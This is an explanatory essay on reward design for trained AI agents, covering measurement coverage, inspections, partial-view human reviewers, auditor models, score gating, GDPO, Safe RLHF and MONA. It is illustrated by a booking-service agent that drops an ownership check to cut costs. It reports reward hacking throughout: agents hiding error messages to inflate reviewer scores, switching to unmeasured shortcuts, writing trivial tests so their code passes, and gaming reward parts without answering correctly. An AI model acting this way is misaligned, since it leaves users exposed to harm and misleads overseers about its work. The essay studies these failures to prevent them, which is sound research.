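Suppose Hart's builder has two shortcuts that save the same amount, and using one leaves nothing for the other to save. Each dollar spent on the first does 6 dollars of harm, which the government can measure, while each dollar spent on the second does 10 dollars of harm, which it can't measure. Without charges, the builder is indifferent between them, so I assume he takes the first. The net gain is −2, as before.

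If the government now charges him for the first shortcut, he switches to the second. He spends 2 on it, and the net gain falls to $10-2\times10=-10$. Raising the charge doesn't help, because it doesn't apply to the second shortcut. A designer who added up the two harms might mistakenly think the measurement was good enough, since it covers 6 of the 16 dollars, or 37.5%, and covering a third was enough when there was only one shortcut.

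The agent could make a similar substitution in the booking service. Instead of dropping the ownership check, it could have the program reuse the result of each check for a month. This would save nearly as many database queries, and the program would still pass a test that logs in as a stranger. But someone a guest has removed from a booking, perhaps after a separation, could still look up where that guest is staying.

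Measuring the first shortcut sometimes helps. If the hidden harm were 4 per dollar instead of 10, the switch would raise the net gain from −2 to 2. To judge whether measuring will help, the designer needs some idea of what the system will do instead. A cost weight of one third works without this knowledge because it acts on the saving that both shortcuts share, making both unprofitable.

Noise and coverage are easy to confuse when a language model does the checking. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where an agent must confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it. Mohammadi copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a skipped eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged.

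A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four types, but it flagged the correct originals equally often. So $h-f$ was zero, and no penalty based on its verdicts could have discouraged the faults. Reporting only the share of faults caught can make such a judge look useful. A smaller model in the same study caught 99% of all faults, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs.

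The judge did much better when it could see every step and was told to check each one. It caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of 100 correct runs. When Mohammadi showed it every step but asked only about the reply, the share of faults it caught minus the share of correct runs it flagged was 0.69 instead of 1. Coverage therefore depends on what the judge is asked to check as well as what it can see.

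Some inserted faults were promises to the customer that nothing in the record supported. The better judge reliably caught only one of the four promises used, and it caught the other three once in 42 attempts. The faults in this study were artificial and the desk was simple, so the perfect score may not carry over to an agent's own mistakes. The judge that saw only the reply would have failed in any setting, because its input didn't contain the fault.

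George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective will not, in general, produce the best possible behaviour, even from someone who doesn't mind risk. How well such pay works depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by two quantities, distortion and risk, which correspond roughly to poor coverage and noise.

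A small invented model illustrates distortion. A system can work on better design, where each unit saves 1 in running cost and is worth 2 in total, or on shortcuts, where each unit saves 1 but is worth −1 in total because it does 2 of harm. A negative amount of shortcut means added protection. Doing $x$ of either activity costs $x^2/2$. Write the true values as $f=(2,-1)$ and the amounts that enter the reward as $g=(1,\,1-2m)$. If the designer chooses the best possible weight for this reward, the system achieves the following fraction of the attainable value:

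$$\frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{|f|^2\,|g|^2}$$

This rises from 10% with no harm measured to 80% with half of it measured. Only a change in the proportions of $g$ helps. Multiplying $g$ by ten or adding random noise to the reward has no effect.

### Paying for inspections

Inspecting work costs money, so economists have asked how much inspection a client should pay for. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023), a client hires a company that can take safety precautions or skip them. The client receives a reward $R$ from the work and pays the company a share $\gamma$ of it. Skipping the precautions saves the company $\kappa$ but causes a disaster with probability $\alpha$. The client can inspect with probability $\beta$, and an inspection reveals only whether the company took precautions. The company gets no pay after a disaster or a failed inspection.

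If the company does the same work otherwise, it takes the precautions when

$$\gamma R\,\bigl[1-(1-\beta)(1-\alpha)\bigr]\ge\kappa$$

Suppose the work is worth 100, precautions cost 5 and skipping them leads to a disaster 1% of the time. Without inspections, even a company that received the whole 100 would skip them, since it would save 5 at an expected loss of only 1. Fallah and Jordan prove more generally that if disasters are rare enough, no share of the reward will make the company careful, so the client has to inspect. In the example, a company that keeps half the reward will take precautions only if the chance of inspection is at least about 9%, or about 4% if it keeps the whole reward.

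Pay and inspection can therefore substitute for each other. When inspections become more expensive, the client buys fewer and pays the company more. When precautions become more expensive, the client also pays more, but the best number of inspections may rise or fall because the higher pay also helps deter shortcuts.

The company can lose at most its pay, but the designer of a trained system can subtract any number from a reward. Another advantage of Fallah and Jordan's inspection does carry over to training, because it examines the precaution itself instead of waiting for a disaster. Attacking a finished program during training likewise finds a missing check before any guest has lost data.

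The paper also covers a client with several companies and a limited number of inspectors. In one case, the client treats companies very differently even though they differ only in inspection cost, and doesn't inspect many of the expensive ones at all. A company can then benefit from making itself hard to inspect. Training could create a similar incentive. If reviewers skip long programs because they take too long to read, the agent is less likely to be penalised for leaving out a check in a long program than in a short one, and training may favour long programs. Reviewing randomly chosen programs, whatever their length, would remove that incentive.

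*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies a client who can buy a second opinion. In one example, a company pays for AI-written code without knowing how capable a model the provider used. Checking whether the code compiles is almost free, and a skilled programmer can review it for a fee. The client decides in advance which results to send for review and what to pay in each case.

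In their simple example, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the client, bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing, and only a review costing 1 can tell them apart. If the client reviews everything and pays 1 for good work, it keeps $2-1-1=0$ per piece. If it instead reviews one piece in ten at random and pays 10 for each good piece it reviews, the provider still earns 1 per good piece on average, but reviews cost only 0.1 per piece and the client keeps 0.9. With one review in a hundred and a payment of 100, the client keeps 0.99.

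Making reviews rarer always improves the contract, so no best contract exists. Garbuz and colleagues regard contracts with extremely rare reviews as impractical, because no client could afford the largest payments and even a slightly cautious provider would refuse the gamble. They ensure that a best contract exists by adding a restriction, such as forbidding the client to pay more after a review than without one.

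Neither objection applies to a trained agent, because the designer can give it a reward of a million without spending any money, and the agent can't refuse it. Slower learning, as worked out above, limits how rare the reviews can be. With one review in a million, training would usually end before the first large reward.

Garbuz and colleagues also construct a version of the coverage problem in which each kind of bad work shows up only when the client reviews at least one of two particular results. If the client reviews neither, the provider can do that kind of bad work without being caught, however thoroughly the client reviews everything else. Finding the cheapest set of reviews that can reveal every kind of bad work is computationally hard in general. A designer therefore gains much less from a second test for the same shortcut than from a first test for another.

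### Reviewers who see part of the work

Much training relies on human judgement instead of tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of attempts, and a program uses their choices to work out what to reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if these people see only part of what the system did.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs software and a reviewer reads the log. The assistant can run a command in a way that suppresses error messages, so when the log doesn't mention the installation, the reviewer can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A reviewer who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and training then teaches the assistant to hide its errors. They call this deceptive inflation, which means a system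 raises its score by making people overestimate its work more than they otherwise would.

Suspicious reviewers cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message. A reviewer who takes silence to mean that nothing happened will favour an assistant that prints a long, detailed log, even though the reviewer would rather not read it. This is overjustification, in which a system does worse work to keep people from underestimating it. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

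Lang and colleagues prove that these two faults are hard to avoid. They assume that each course of events always produces the same observations. Under that assumption, a system that is optimal according to such feedback but not in reality must show at least one of the faults when compared with a truly optimal system that the feedback doesn't favour.

Standard training assumes the reviewer saw everything, which is part of the problem. A program given an accurate account of what the reviewer saw and believed could correct for this. Under certain conditions, including a reviewer who reasons correctly about probabilities, enough comparisons would then reveal what the reviewer values if the only flaw in the observations is noise. If information is missing, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression,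 so the reviewer's choices can't reveal how much worse suppression is. Reviewers who look only at the booking service's pages have the same difficulty, since the pages look the same with and without the ownership check.

A program that modelled the reviewer's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, while the standard method found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would not be enough to identify the best behaviour.

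Nobody knows a real reviewer's beliefs this precisely, but *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that a designer may not need to. A broader model of those beliefs can suffice if it is flexible enough to contain the true one in a suitable sense. The paper sketches a way to build such a model from existing AI models, but this remains a proposal. Such a model would help interpret reviewers' reports, but it couldn't reveal facts that don't affect what reviewers see.

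Sometimes reviewers see the harm but not its cause. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had a coding agent build a 3D scene of a house with trees and cars. One person looked at the finished pictures and told the agent what was wrong. In three groups of ten attempts each, with increasingly detailed instructions, no scene met all four requirements.

The agent kept switching between two errors. When it counted the ground as an obstacle, it found no free place for anything, so the trees or cars went missing. After the reviewer complained, it left the house out of its collision checks, and objects overlapped. After the next complaint, it made the first error again. Wang and Wang then added one coding instruction, to ignore the ground when checking for collisions, and the agent succeeded within three rounds in each of three tests.

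The experiment gave feedback only as comments, and no reward changed the model. It also had only one reviewer and one task, so it can't show how common the problem is. But a guest's complaint about the booking service could mislead in the same way. "A stranger knew my travel dates" could mean a missing ownership check, a stolen password or a misdirected email. Penalizing the agent for every such complaint would add noise to its reward, and would have little effect on whether it includes the ownership check unless somebody traced the cause.

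### Harm that appears after training

Some harm takes longer to appear than a designer can wait. Suppose a missing ownership check leads to a leak after six months on average, with the same chance each week, and the designer runs every finished program for one week before scoring it. The leak appears during that week only about 4% of the time, so the measure is noisy. In principle, a penalty about 26 times as large makes up for the leaks it misses.

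Waiting a week for leaks doesn't catch shortcuts that do harm only later. For example, the agent could save money by never deleting old bookings, which would cause no trouble in the first week but would make a leak years later much worse. If the designer penalizes only harm in the first week, shortcuts with delayed effects become relatively more attractive, just as penalizing the visible shortcut made the hidden one more attractive.

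*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) shows that waiting to see what follows a step does change how an evaluator judges it. A judge scored 2,849 actions from 167 recorded attempts at long tasks, first seeing only the earlier steps and then progressively more of what followed. Seeing an action's immediate result moved it by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking of the about 17 actions in its attempt, and seeing the whole attempt moved it by 3.30 places. In one attempt, the agent opened a microwave, which seemed of little use until the agent heated a mug in it one step later. The judge's score for opening the door then rose to 0.66, and to 0.76 with the whole attempt in view.

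A score can change without becoming more accurate, though in the case of the mug the new score was clearly more accurate. Even the full view included nothing after the attempt ended, so a judge of the booking agent could read every step, including all the code, and still have no record of what happened to guests the following spring.

The designer can instead reward something already visible that predicts the later harm. For example, a test attack can reveal a missing ownership check long before any stranger exploits it. This works only if the designer knows in advance which faults lead to harm. When a leak reveals a previously unknown fault, a new test can help only the next model, and the programs that earlier models wrote will keep the fault until somebody repairs them.

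### Rewarding a second system for finding faults

A designer may also train one model to look for faults in another's work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economist Gary Becker's account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. One model, the solver, does a task, and another, the auditor, decides whether to investigate the result. Training rewards both models.

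The solver gains $\Omega$ from misbehaving and loses $L$ in reward if an audit catches it. The auditor earns $r_c$ for catching misbehaviour, pays $r_a$ for each audit and loses a further $r_f$ for a false alarm. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour when

$$\text{share of good work}=\frac{r_c-r_a}{r_c+r_f},\qquad \text{share audited}=\frac{\Omega}{L}$$

The first formula doesn't include the solver's penalty $L$. Suppose $\Omega=2$, $L=10$, $r_c=5$ and $r_a=r_f=1$. The auditor then investigates 20% of the work, and 67% of the work is good. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good work at 67%, because the auditor responds to a tougher penalty by auditing less, until misbehaviour is worthwhile for the solver again. Increasing the auditor's reward for a catch, $r_c$, from 5 to 19 would raise the share of good work to 90%.

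This happens only if the auditor's reward determines how often it inspects. If the designer fixes the inspection rate, as in the example of attacking one program in ten, a larger penalty does deter shortcuts.

Agarwal and colleagues find that two models in training won't generally settle at this balance, so they use a controlling program to adjust the rewards during training. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter coding model, which is small by current standards. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write one test meant to expose an error. After each round, the controlling program chose one of eight sets of rewards.

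With adjustable rewards, the share of tasks the solver got wrong fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%, so adjustable rewards cut wrong answers by 52% compared with the best alternative. On a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 57% with adjustable rewards and 84% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward, a relative reduction of 32%.

These results are preliminary because Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance. On LiveCodeBench, the solver declined many more tasks, solved fewer overall than the model with the simple fixed reward, and scored lower than the untrained model on the designers' own measure of value. Tests with known answers determined which programs were wrong, so the experiment covers only errors that a designer can already score. It provides no evidence that an auditor would find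 a harm that nobody had thought to test for.

### Measures kept for checking

The controlling program chose rewards using one set of evaluations, and Agarwal and colleagues made their main comparison with another set that had no influence on training. Training a system against a detector can make the detector less reliable, which is a reason to keep some measures only for checking, as this experiment did.

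Keeping a measure out of the reward gives up some deterrence, but the worked case suggests that the loss may be small. At full cost weight, penalizing a third of the harm is enough to remove the shortcut, and penalizing more has no further effect. If the designer could measure half of the harm, the measurements beyond that third could be left out of the reward.

It matters which tests the designer keeps out of the reward. Another copy of the stranger's attack would confirm that the agent writes ownership checks, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had switched to remembering old permissions. For that, the designer needs a test in which a guest removes someone from a booking and that person then tries to open it. If the agent's code fails this test more often after the stranger's attack is added to the reward, the agent has probably moved from the visible shortcut to the hidden one. The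 designer can then lower the weight on cost, which reduces the incentive for both shortcuts.

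## If several qualities are measured, should their scores be added up?

A designer who measures several qualities still needs a rule for combining the scores, because training can only make an attempt more or less likely. The rule determines which qualities the agent can sacrifice to improve others. The simplest rule is to add the scores, which lets a gain in any one make up for a loss in any other.

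### Adding the scores

Suppose an agent can answer questions in two ways. A careful answer is correct with probability $p$ but takes a lot of computation, so it scores only 0.2 for economy. A careless answer is always wrong and scores 1 for economy. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus the economy score multiplied by a weight $v$. On average the careful answer earns $p+0.2v$ and the careless one earns $v$, so carelessness pays once

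$$v>\frac{p}{0.8}$$

If careful answers are always correct, this happens only when $v$ exceeds 1.25. On hard questions, where careful answers are correct only one time in five, it happens when $v$ exceeds 0.25. With a weight of 0.5, training would therefore favour careful answers on the easy questions and giving up on the hard ones.

Some designers choose a weight small enough that no bonus can outweigh a correct answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents with a bonus for finding relevant material and gives the bonus a weight of 0.25. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But this guarantee applies to finished answers, and an agent must choose how to work before knowing whether its answer will be correct. If the bonus were for economy, the careful and careless answers would tie at $p=0.2$, and the careless one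 would score higher on harder questions.

Lowering the weight further, which often helped in Hart's model, may have no effect at all in training. Suppose every attempt in a group earns the same score $c$ for correctness, and attempt $i$ has economy score $e_i$. The usual training formula then gives

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{(c+v e_i)-(c+v\bar e)}{v\,\operatorname{std}(e)}=\frac{e_i-\bar e}{\operatorname{std}(e)}$$

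where $\bar e$ is the group's average economy score. The weight has cancelled out. All four versions of the booking service pass the tests, so a cost weight of 0.01 pushes the agent towards the missing ownership check exactly as hard as a weight of 1. A low weight matters only in groups where some attempts pass and others fail, unless the designer stops dividing by the standard deviation.

### Counting economy only when the answer is correct

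A gate is a rule under which one score counts only if another is good enough. If economy counts only for correct answers, the careful answer earns $p(1+0.2v)$ on average and the careless one earns nothing. The careful answer then scores higher at every weight, however hard the question, as long as it is sometimes correct. Wang and colleagues used such a gate in their reward for secure code, which gave credit for security only if the code worked.

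A gate removes the reward for economy when an answer is wrong, but a method that is wrong more often can still earn more if its correct answers are economical enough. Suppose a thorough method is correct 90% of the time and scores 0.2 for economy, while a quick method is correct 60% of the time and scores 0.8. The quick method earns more once $v$ exceeds 0.5 under the sum, or 1 under the gate.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes what happened when he used first a sum and then a gate. He was training a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. His reward added up five parts:

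- a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matched the right one
- a bonus for answers supported by the passages the agent had found
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for badly formed search commands

The agent improved at first. Then, between about step 500 and step 1,000 of training, the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward was about 0.50 and showed no sign of a problem. By step 1,000, about 88% of its answers counted as supported by the passages, and it was running only about one search per question. Training broke down at step 1,302, with answers hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416, so he concluded that the reward was the problem.

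Verma's explanation is that the agent could collect the easier points without being right. A single search keeps the penalties low, and an answer can repeat words from a passage without answering the question. Verma also says the agent learned to search a lot, but his own figure is one search per question. It looks more like the agent limited its searches to keep the penalties low.

He then changed the reward to

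$$r=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,(\text{support bonus}-\text{penalties})$$

where $F$ is the score for correctness and $\sigma(F)=1/(1+e^{-F})$. The factor $F\,\sigma(F)$ is zero for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully right one. Verma preferred this gradual gate to an abrupt one because an almost correct answer still earns something for good support. The gate also cancels the penalties on wrong answers, so a wrong answer after ten searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one.

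Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from gaining reward by getting worse, and he used it for his best agents. In a comparison run without the gate, the agent kept learning but did worse. Rewarding correctness alone, without economy, did not work either. The agent made large numbers of useless searches, and training collapsed by about step 600.

These results are suggestive at best. Verma didn't finish the runs that would have shown how much each part of the reward contributed. One ran out of memory, he paused another, and a third never started. His best agent also used a separate technique for keeping training stable. In two evaluations, each with 500 questions per set, that agent averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. He hasn't resolved the difference, which is larger than the fall in accuracy that led him to add the gate.

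A gate also fails if the agent almost never succeeds. If one attempt in a hundred is correct and the agent makes eight attempts per question, about 92% of groups contain no correct answer. Every attempt in those groups earns zero, so the agent learns nothing from them. Verma recommends training such an agent on worked examples first, or giving partial credit.

### Normalising each score before adding

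Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trace another problem to the order of the calculations. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail scores and the agent makes two attempts in each group. In one group, the first attempt fails both tests and the second passes one. In another group, the first attempt also fails both, but the second passes both. If training adds the scores first and then applies the usual formula, the better attempt gets $\hat{A}=1$ in both groups, although it passed more tests in the second group.

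GDPO applies the formula to each score separately and then adds the results. The better attempt now gets 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. Finally, GDPO rescales these sums across all the groups in a batch, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger.

Normalising each score separately preserves information, but the agent can still trade one score for another. For example, half the attempts in a group might be careful and half careless. On easy questions, where careful answers are always correct, careless attempts get a higher average reward once the economy weight exceeds 1, compared with 1.25 for the plain sum. On hard questions, where careful answers are correct one time in five, the threshold is about 0.33 instead of 0.25. Separate normalisation therefore discourages carelessness slightly more than the plain sum on hard questions and slightly less on easy ones.

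Normalising each score separately also discards the size of a saving. If the server bills in a group differ by only a few cents, dividing by their standard deviation makes those cents count as much as hundreds of dollars would in another group. A designer may have to ignore very small differences in cost so that the agent doesn't give up something valuable to save a few cents.

Liu and colleagues first compared GDPO with the ordinary method on a task in which a model had to call software tools correctly and in a required format. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from the ordinary method's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains were smaller for a model twice as large. When they tried the ordinary method without dividing by the standard deviation, the small model's correct formatting fell to 0%. Leaving out the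 division would keep a low cost weight from cancelling out, but it may stop the agent from learning one of the scores at all.

Their mathematics experiment is more relevant to cost-saving. It rewarded answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens long. With both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the full score for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Writing less is easier than solving harder problems, so the model learned it first.

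The table gives the results of a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In the last two rows, the length score counts only if the answer is correct.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None with these rewards | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Plain sum with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

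Without the gate, both methods made the answers much shorter and less accurate. On MATH, an easier set of problems, accuracy hardly changed. This fits the careful and careless example, where a reward for economy does more damage when correct answers are rare. The table doesn't include a model rewarded only for correctness, so some of the loss may have other causes.

Adding the gate to GDPO raised accuracy on AIME by 4.6 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is fewer than one and a half problems. On the other four problem sets, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

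Liu and colleagues also lowered the weight on length without using a gate. At 0.75 and 0.5, the model exceeded the limit about as rarely as at full weight. It clearly wrote more long answers on AIME only at 0.25. For the plain sum, it helps explain this that the weight cancels in any group where every answer is wrong, because only length distinguishes the attempts. Lowering the weight had a steady effect once they added the gate, so a designer may need a gate before adjusting the weight works reliably.

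Other researchers have since adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves instructions for generating images, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent. But Verma calls GDPO an idea that failed.

### Setting a limit on harm

A designer may not want to decide how much economy or helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm. They can instead set a limit on harm and let the system do as well as it can on everything else within that limit.

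*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early example for language models. Dai and colleagues asked people to compare two responses on helpfulness and harm separately. Before that, people had usually picked the better response overall, even when one was more helpful and the other safer. Two people agreed 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% for a single overall judgement.

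From these judgements they trained two models. The reward model scores helpfulness, $R$. The "cost model" scores harm, $C$, and has nothing to do with money. Its score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Training then looks for the behaviour that achieves

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over responses and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. In practice, the system maximises $R-\lambda C$. The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for each unit of harm. The training program raises it while average harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below.

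In the example of careful and careless answers, suppose the system earns its economy score, each wrong answer counts as one unit of harm, and at most 5% of answers may be wrong. If careful answers are always correct, a careless answer gains 0.8 in economy and adds one unit of harm, so it earns more reward overall as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.8. Training starts with no penalty, so careless answers spread. Once errors pass 5%, $\lambda$ climbs above 0.8 and the system returns to careful answers. The penalty ends up close to 0.8, with about one careless answer in twenty. The designer didn't have to know this value in advance, but the system uses the whole 5% because the constraint doesn't penalize harm below the limit.

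If even careful answers are correct only one time in five, no behaviour can keep errors under 5%. The penalty then keeps rising until being economical hardly affects the reward. The designer has to choose a limit the system can meet.

Dai and colleagues trained a small model this way for three rounds, and the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The test prompts covered the same 14 categories of harm that people had used to label the training data, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of harm.

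They also compared one round of the method with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one quality at the expense of the other, and penalties of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable one, with GPT-4 as the judge. In theory, fixing $\lambda$ at the value the adjustable penalty finally reaches would lead to the same result, provided training includes a penalty for straying from the reference model and runs until it finds the best behaviour. With an adjustable penalty, the designer doesn't have to search for that value, and none of the seven may have been close to it.

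Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be harmless, but that was hard to enforce in training, so they limited the average harm score instead. An average can hide a serious failure, since one response with a harm score of 9 and nine with scores of −1 average to zero.

Several later methods address this weakness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains that HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit, and that RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of only the average. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm as the model writes its response. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that also process images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

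### Putting one quality first

Under a strict order of priority, economy matters only between options that are equally likely to be correct, so the careful answer ranks higher whenever $p$ is above zero. No single positive weight $v$ in a sum can guarantee this, because for any such $v$, some questions are hard enough that $p$ is below $0.8v$.

The drawback of this rule is that it allows no trade-offs. A method that is correct 90.1% of the time beats one that is correct 90% of the time, even if it costs a thousand times as much. Few designers would want that for a booking service, though some might for a medical device.

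A strict order is also hard to apply in training, because training only gives estimates of $p$. If the agent tries the careful method eight times on a question where it works one time in five, all eight attempts fail about 17% of the time. The careful and careless methods then appear tied on correctness, and the careless one ranks higher because it is cheaper. To avoid this, the designer needs many more attempts or has to treat small measured differences as uncertain.

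### Can one number express every goal?

These rules are part of a wider dispute. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. They defined reward as a single number, which they said can represent a weighted combination of goals. They also argued that a solution to the general problem of maximising this reward would cover special cases such as learning with several objectives.

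Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a list of scores is the more general case, since a single number is a list with one entry. They also pointed out that weighted sums never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose one version of the booking service scores 1 for privacy and 0 for economy, a second scores 0 for privacy and 1 for economy, and a third scores 0.4 for both. With weight $a$ on privacy and $1-a$ on economy, their sums are $a$, $1-a$ and 0.4. A designer who wanted at least 0.3 on both scores would have to choose the third version, but no choice of weights selects it, because one of the first two sums is always at least 0.5.

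This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a single reward can be calculated in other ways. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the compromise gets 0.4 and the other two versions get 0. Verma's gated reward is also a single number. The best argument for Silver and colleagues' side is that a designer who can rank all the outcomes consistently can usually express the ranking as one number, and training has to follow one direction anyway.

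A system cannot pursue every goal by maximising a sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to work. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these conditions exclude goals that involve outcomes nobody can rank against each other, or values with no common measure. Following a strict order of priority is one such goal, as Vamplew and colleagues also note.

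*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by rewards that depend only on the current situation. Suppose the booking service has two pages, and each may show times on a 12-hour or a 24-hour clock as long as both use the same one. If each page is rewarded separately, the two consistent versions have the same combined reward as the two mixed versions, because each pair contains every page in both formats. The consistent versions therefore can't both score higher than both mixed ones. A reward for the finished service as a whole can score both consistent versions higher.

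Vamplew and colleagues' most persuasive argument for keeping scores separate is practical. They describe a self-driving car trained on one number that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designer has to change the reward and retrain the car. A car trained on separate scores could already have learned several ways of driving for different priorities, and could switch at once. A 2021 preprint of the same paper adds that separate scores help people investigate an accident by showing which goal the system sacrificed and what it would have done with other priorities. Learning several behaviours takes more training, but the designer of a booking service might want the same flexibility after discovering that guests care more about privacy than expected.

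### Harm that no score contains

All these rules protect only the qualities that somebody measures. The careless answer lost under a gate because its error lowered its correctness score. All four versions of the booking service pass their tests, so under a gate on passing tests each gets the full reward for the cost it saved, and the version with the good design but no ownership check gets the highest reward.

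The other rules lead to the same choice. A limit on measured harm has no effect, because the recorded harm is zero in every version and the penalty $\lambda$ falls to zero. Under a strict order of priority, the four versions tie on the tests, so the choice depends on the server bill. If the scores are normalised separately, the test scores have no influence because they don't vary, and the versions are ranked by cost.

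A gate can even make matters worse if it makes the designer feel safe raising the economy weight. With $v=10$, the agent still can't gain from an answer that is always wrong, but in groups where some programs fail their tests, a larger share of the training signal comes from differences in cost among the programs that pass. Those differences depend partly on whether a program includes protections that the tests don't check.

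Adding another score helps with the faults it measures. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues added a reward to GDPO for programs that compile and run without errors. On one set of problems, the share of faulty programs fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the programs passed about as many tests as before. A booking service that shows strangers a guest's travel dates also compiles and runs without errors, so this reward would not have changed it. Separate rewards for each stage would remove the gain from dropping the check, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

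## Does rewarding each stage only for its own work prevent harmful shortcuts?

A designer who gives each stage its own reward can still end up with a combined reward, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step an agent takes with the rewards of later steps too. If the server bill enters the reward when the booking service runs, training passes part of that reward back to the step in which the agent wrote the code. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a training method that stops this.

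Suppose an attempt has $T$ steps and step $t$ earns the reward $r_t$. Ordinary training credits the action at step $t$ with everything earned from then on, sometimes counting later rewards a little less:

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA credits it only with

$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

Here $r_t^{I}$ is the reward the step earns immediately. The approval $r_t^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another model or a written rule, but the estimate must not depend on what the step led to. The training program cuts each recorded attempt into single steps, adds the approval and trains on every step as if it were a whole task.

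MONA doesn't reward the step in which the agent dropped the ownership check for the 200 dollars a month this saved. It doesn't reward that step for the 300 dollars saved by the table of free rooms either, so the agent learns to build the table only if the overseer approves of it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later events. Their proof uses a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it affects. An agent has an incentive to control an event only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that event to a reward that counts, and under MONA no later reward counts. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer or exploit any reward it can get within the same step. If the designer ran a load test as soon as the code was finished and rewarded a low predicted bill, the agent would be rewarded immediately for leaving out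 the check, so MONA would not prevent this shortcut.

### Tests that are too easy

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three artificial settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored each test for being valid and correct. The code's score was the share of the ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length, and it counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. The model trained on 649 problems. Its instructions described it as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn.

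With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. One problem was to write a function that removes adjacent duplicates from a list. The agent tested its code on an empty list, and the code returned an empty list whatever the input.

Suppose thorough tests score 1 for quality and trivial ones 0.9, with quality given a weight of 0.1, and the agent's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the test-writing step's reward, giving $0.1\times1+0.7=0.80$ for thorough tests and $0.1\times0.9+1=1.09$ for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA leaves out the pass rate, so the rewards are 0.1 and 0.09, which favours thorough tests.

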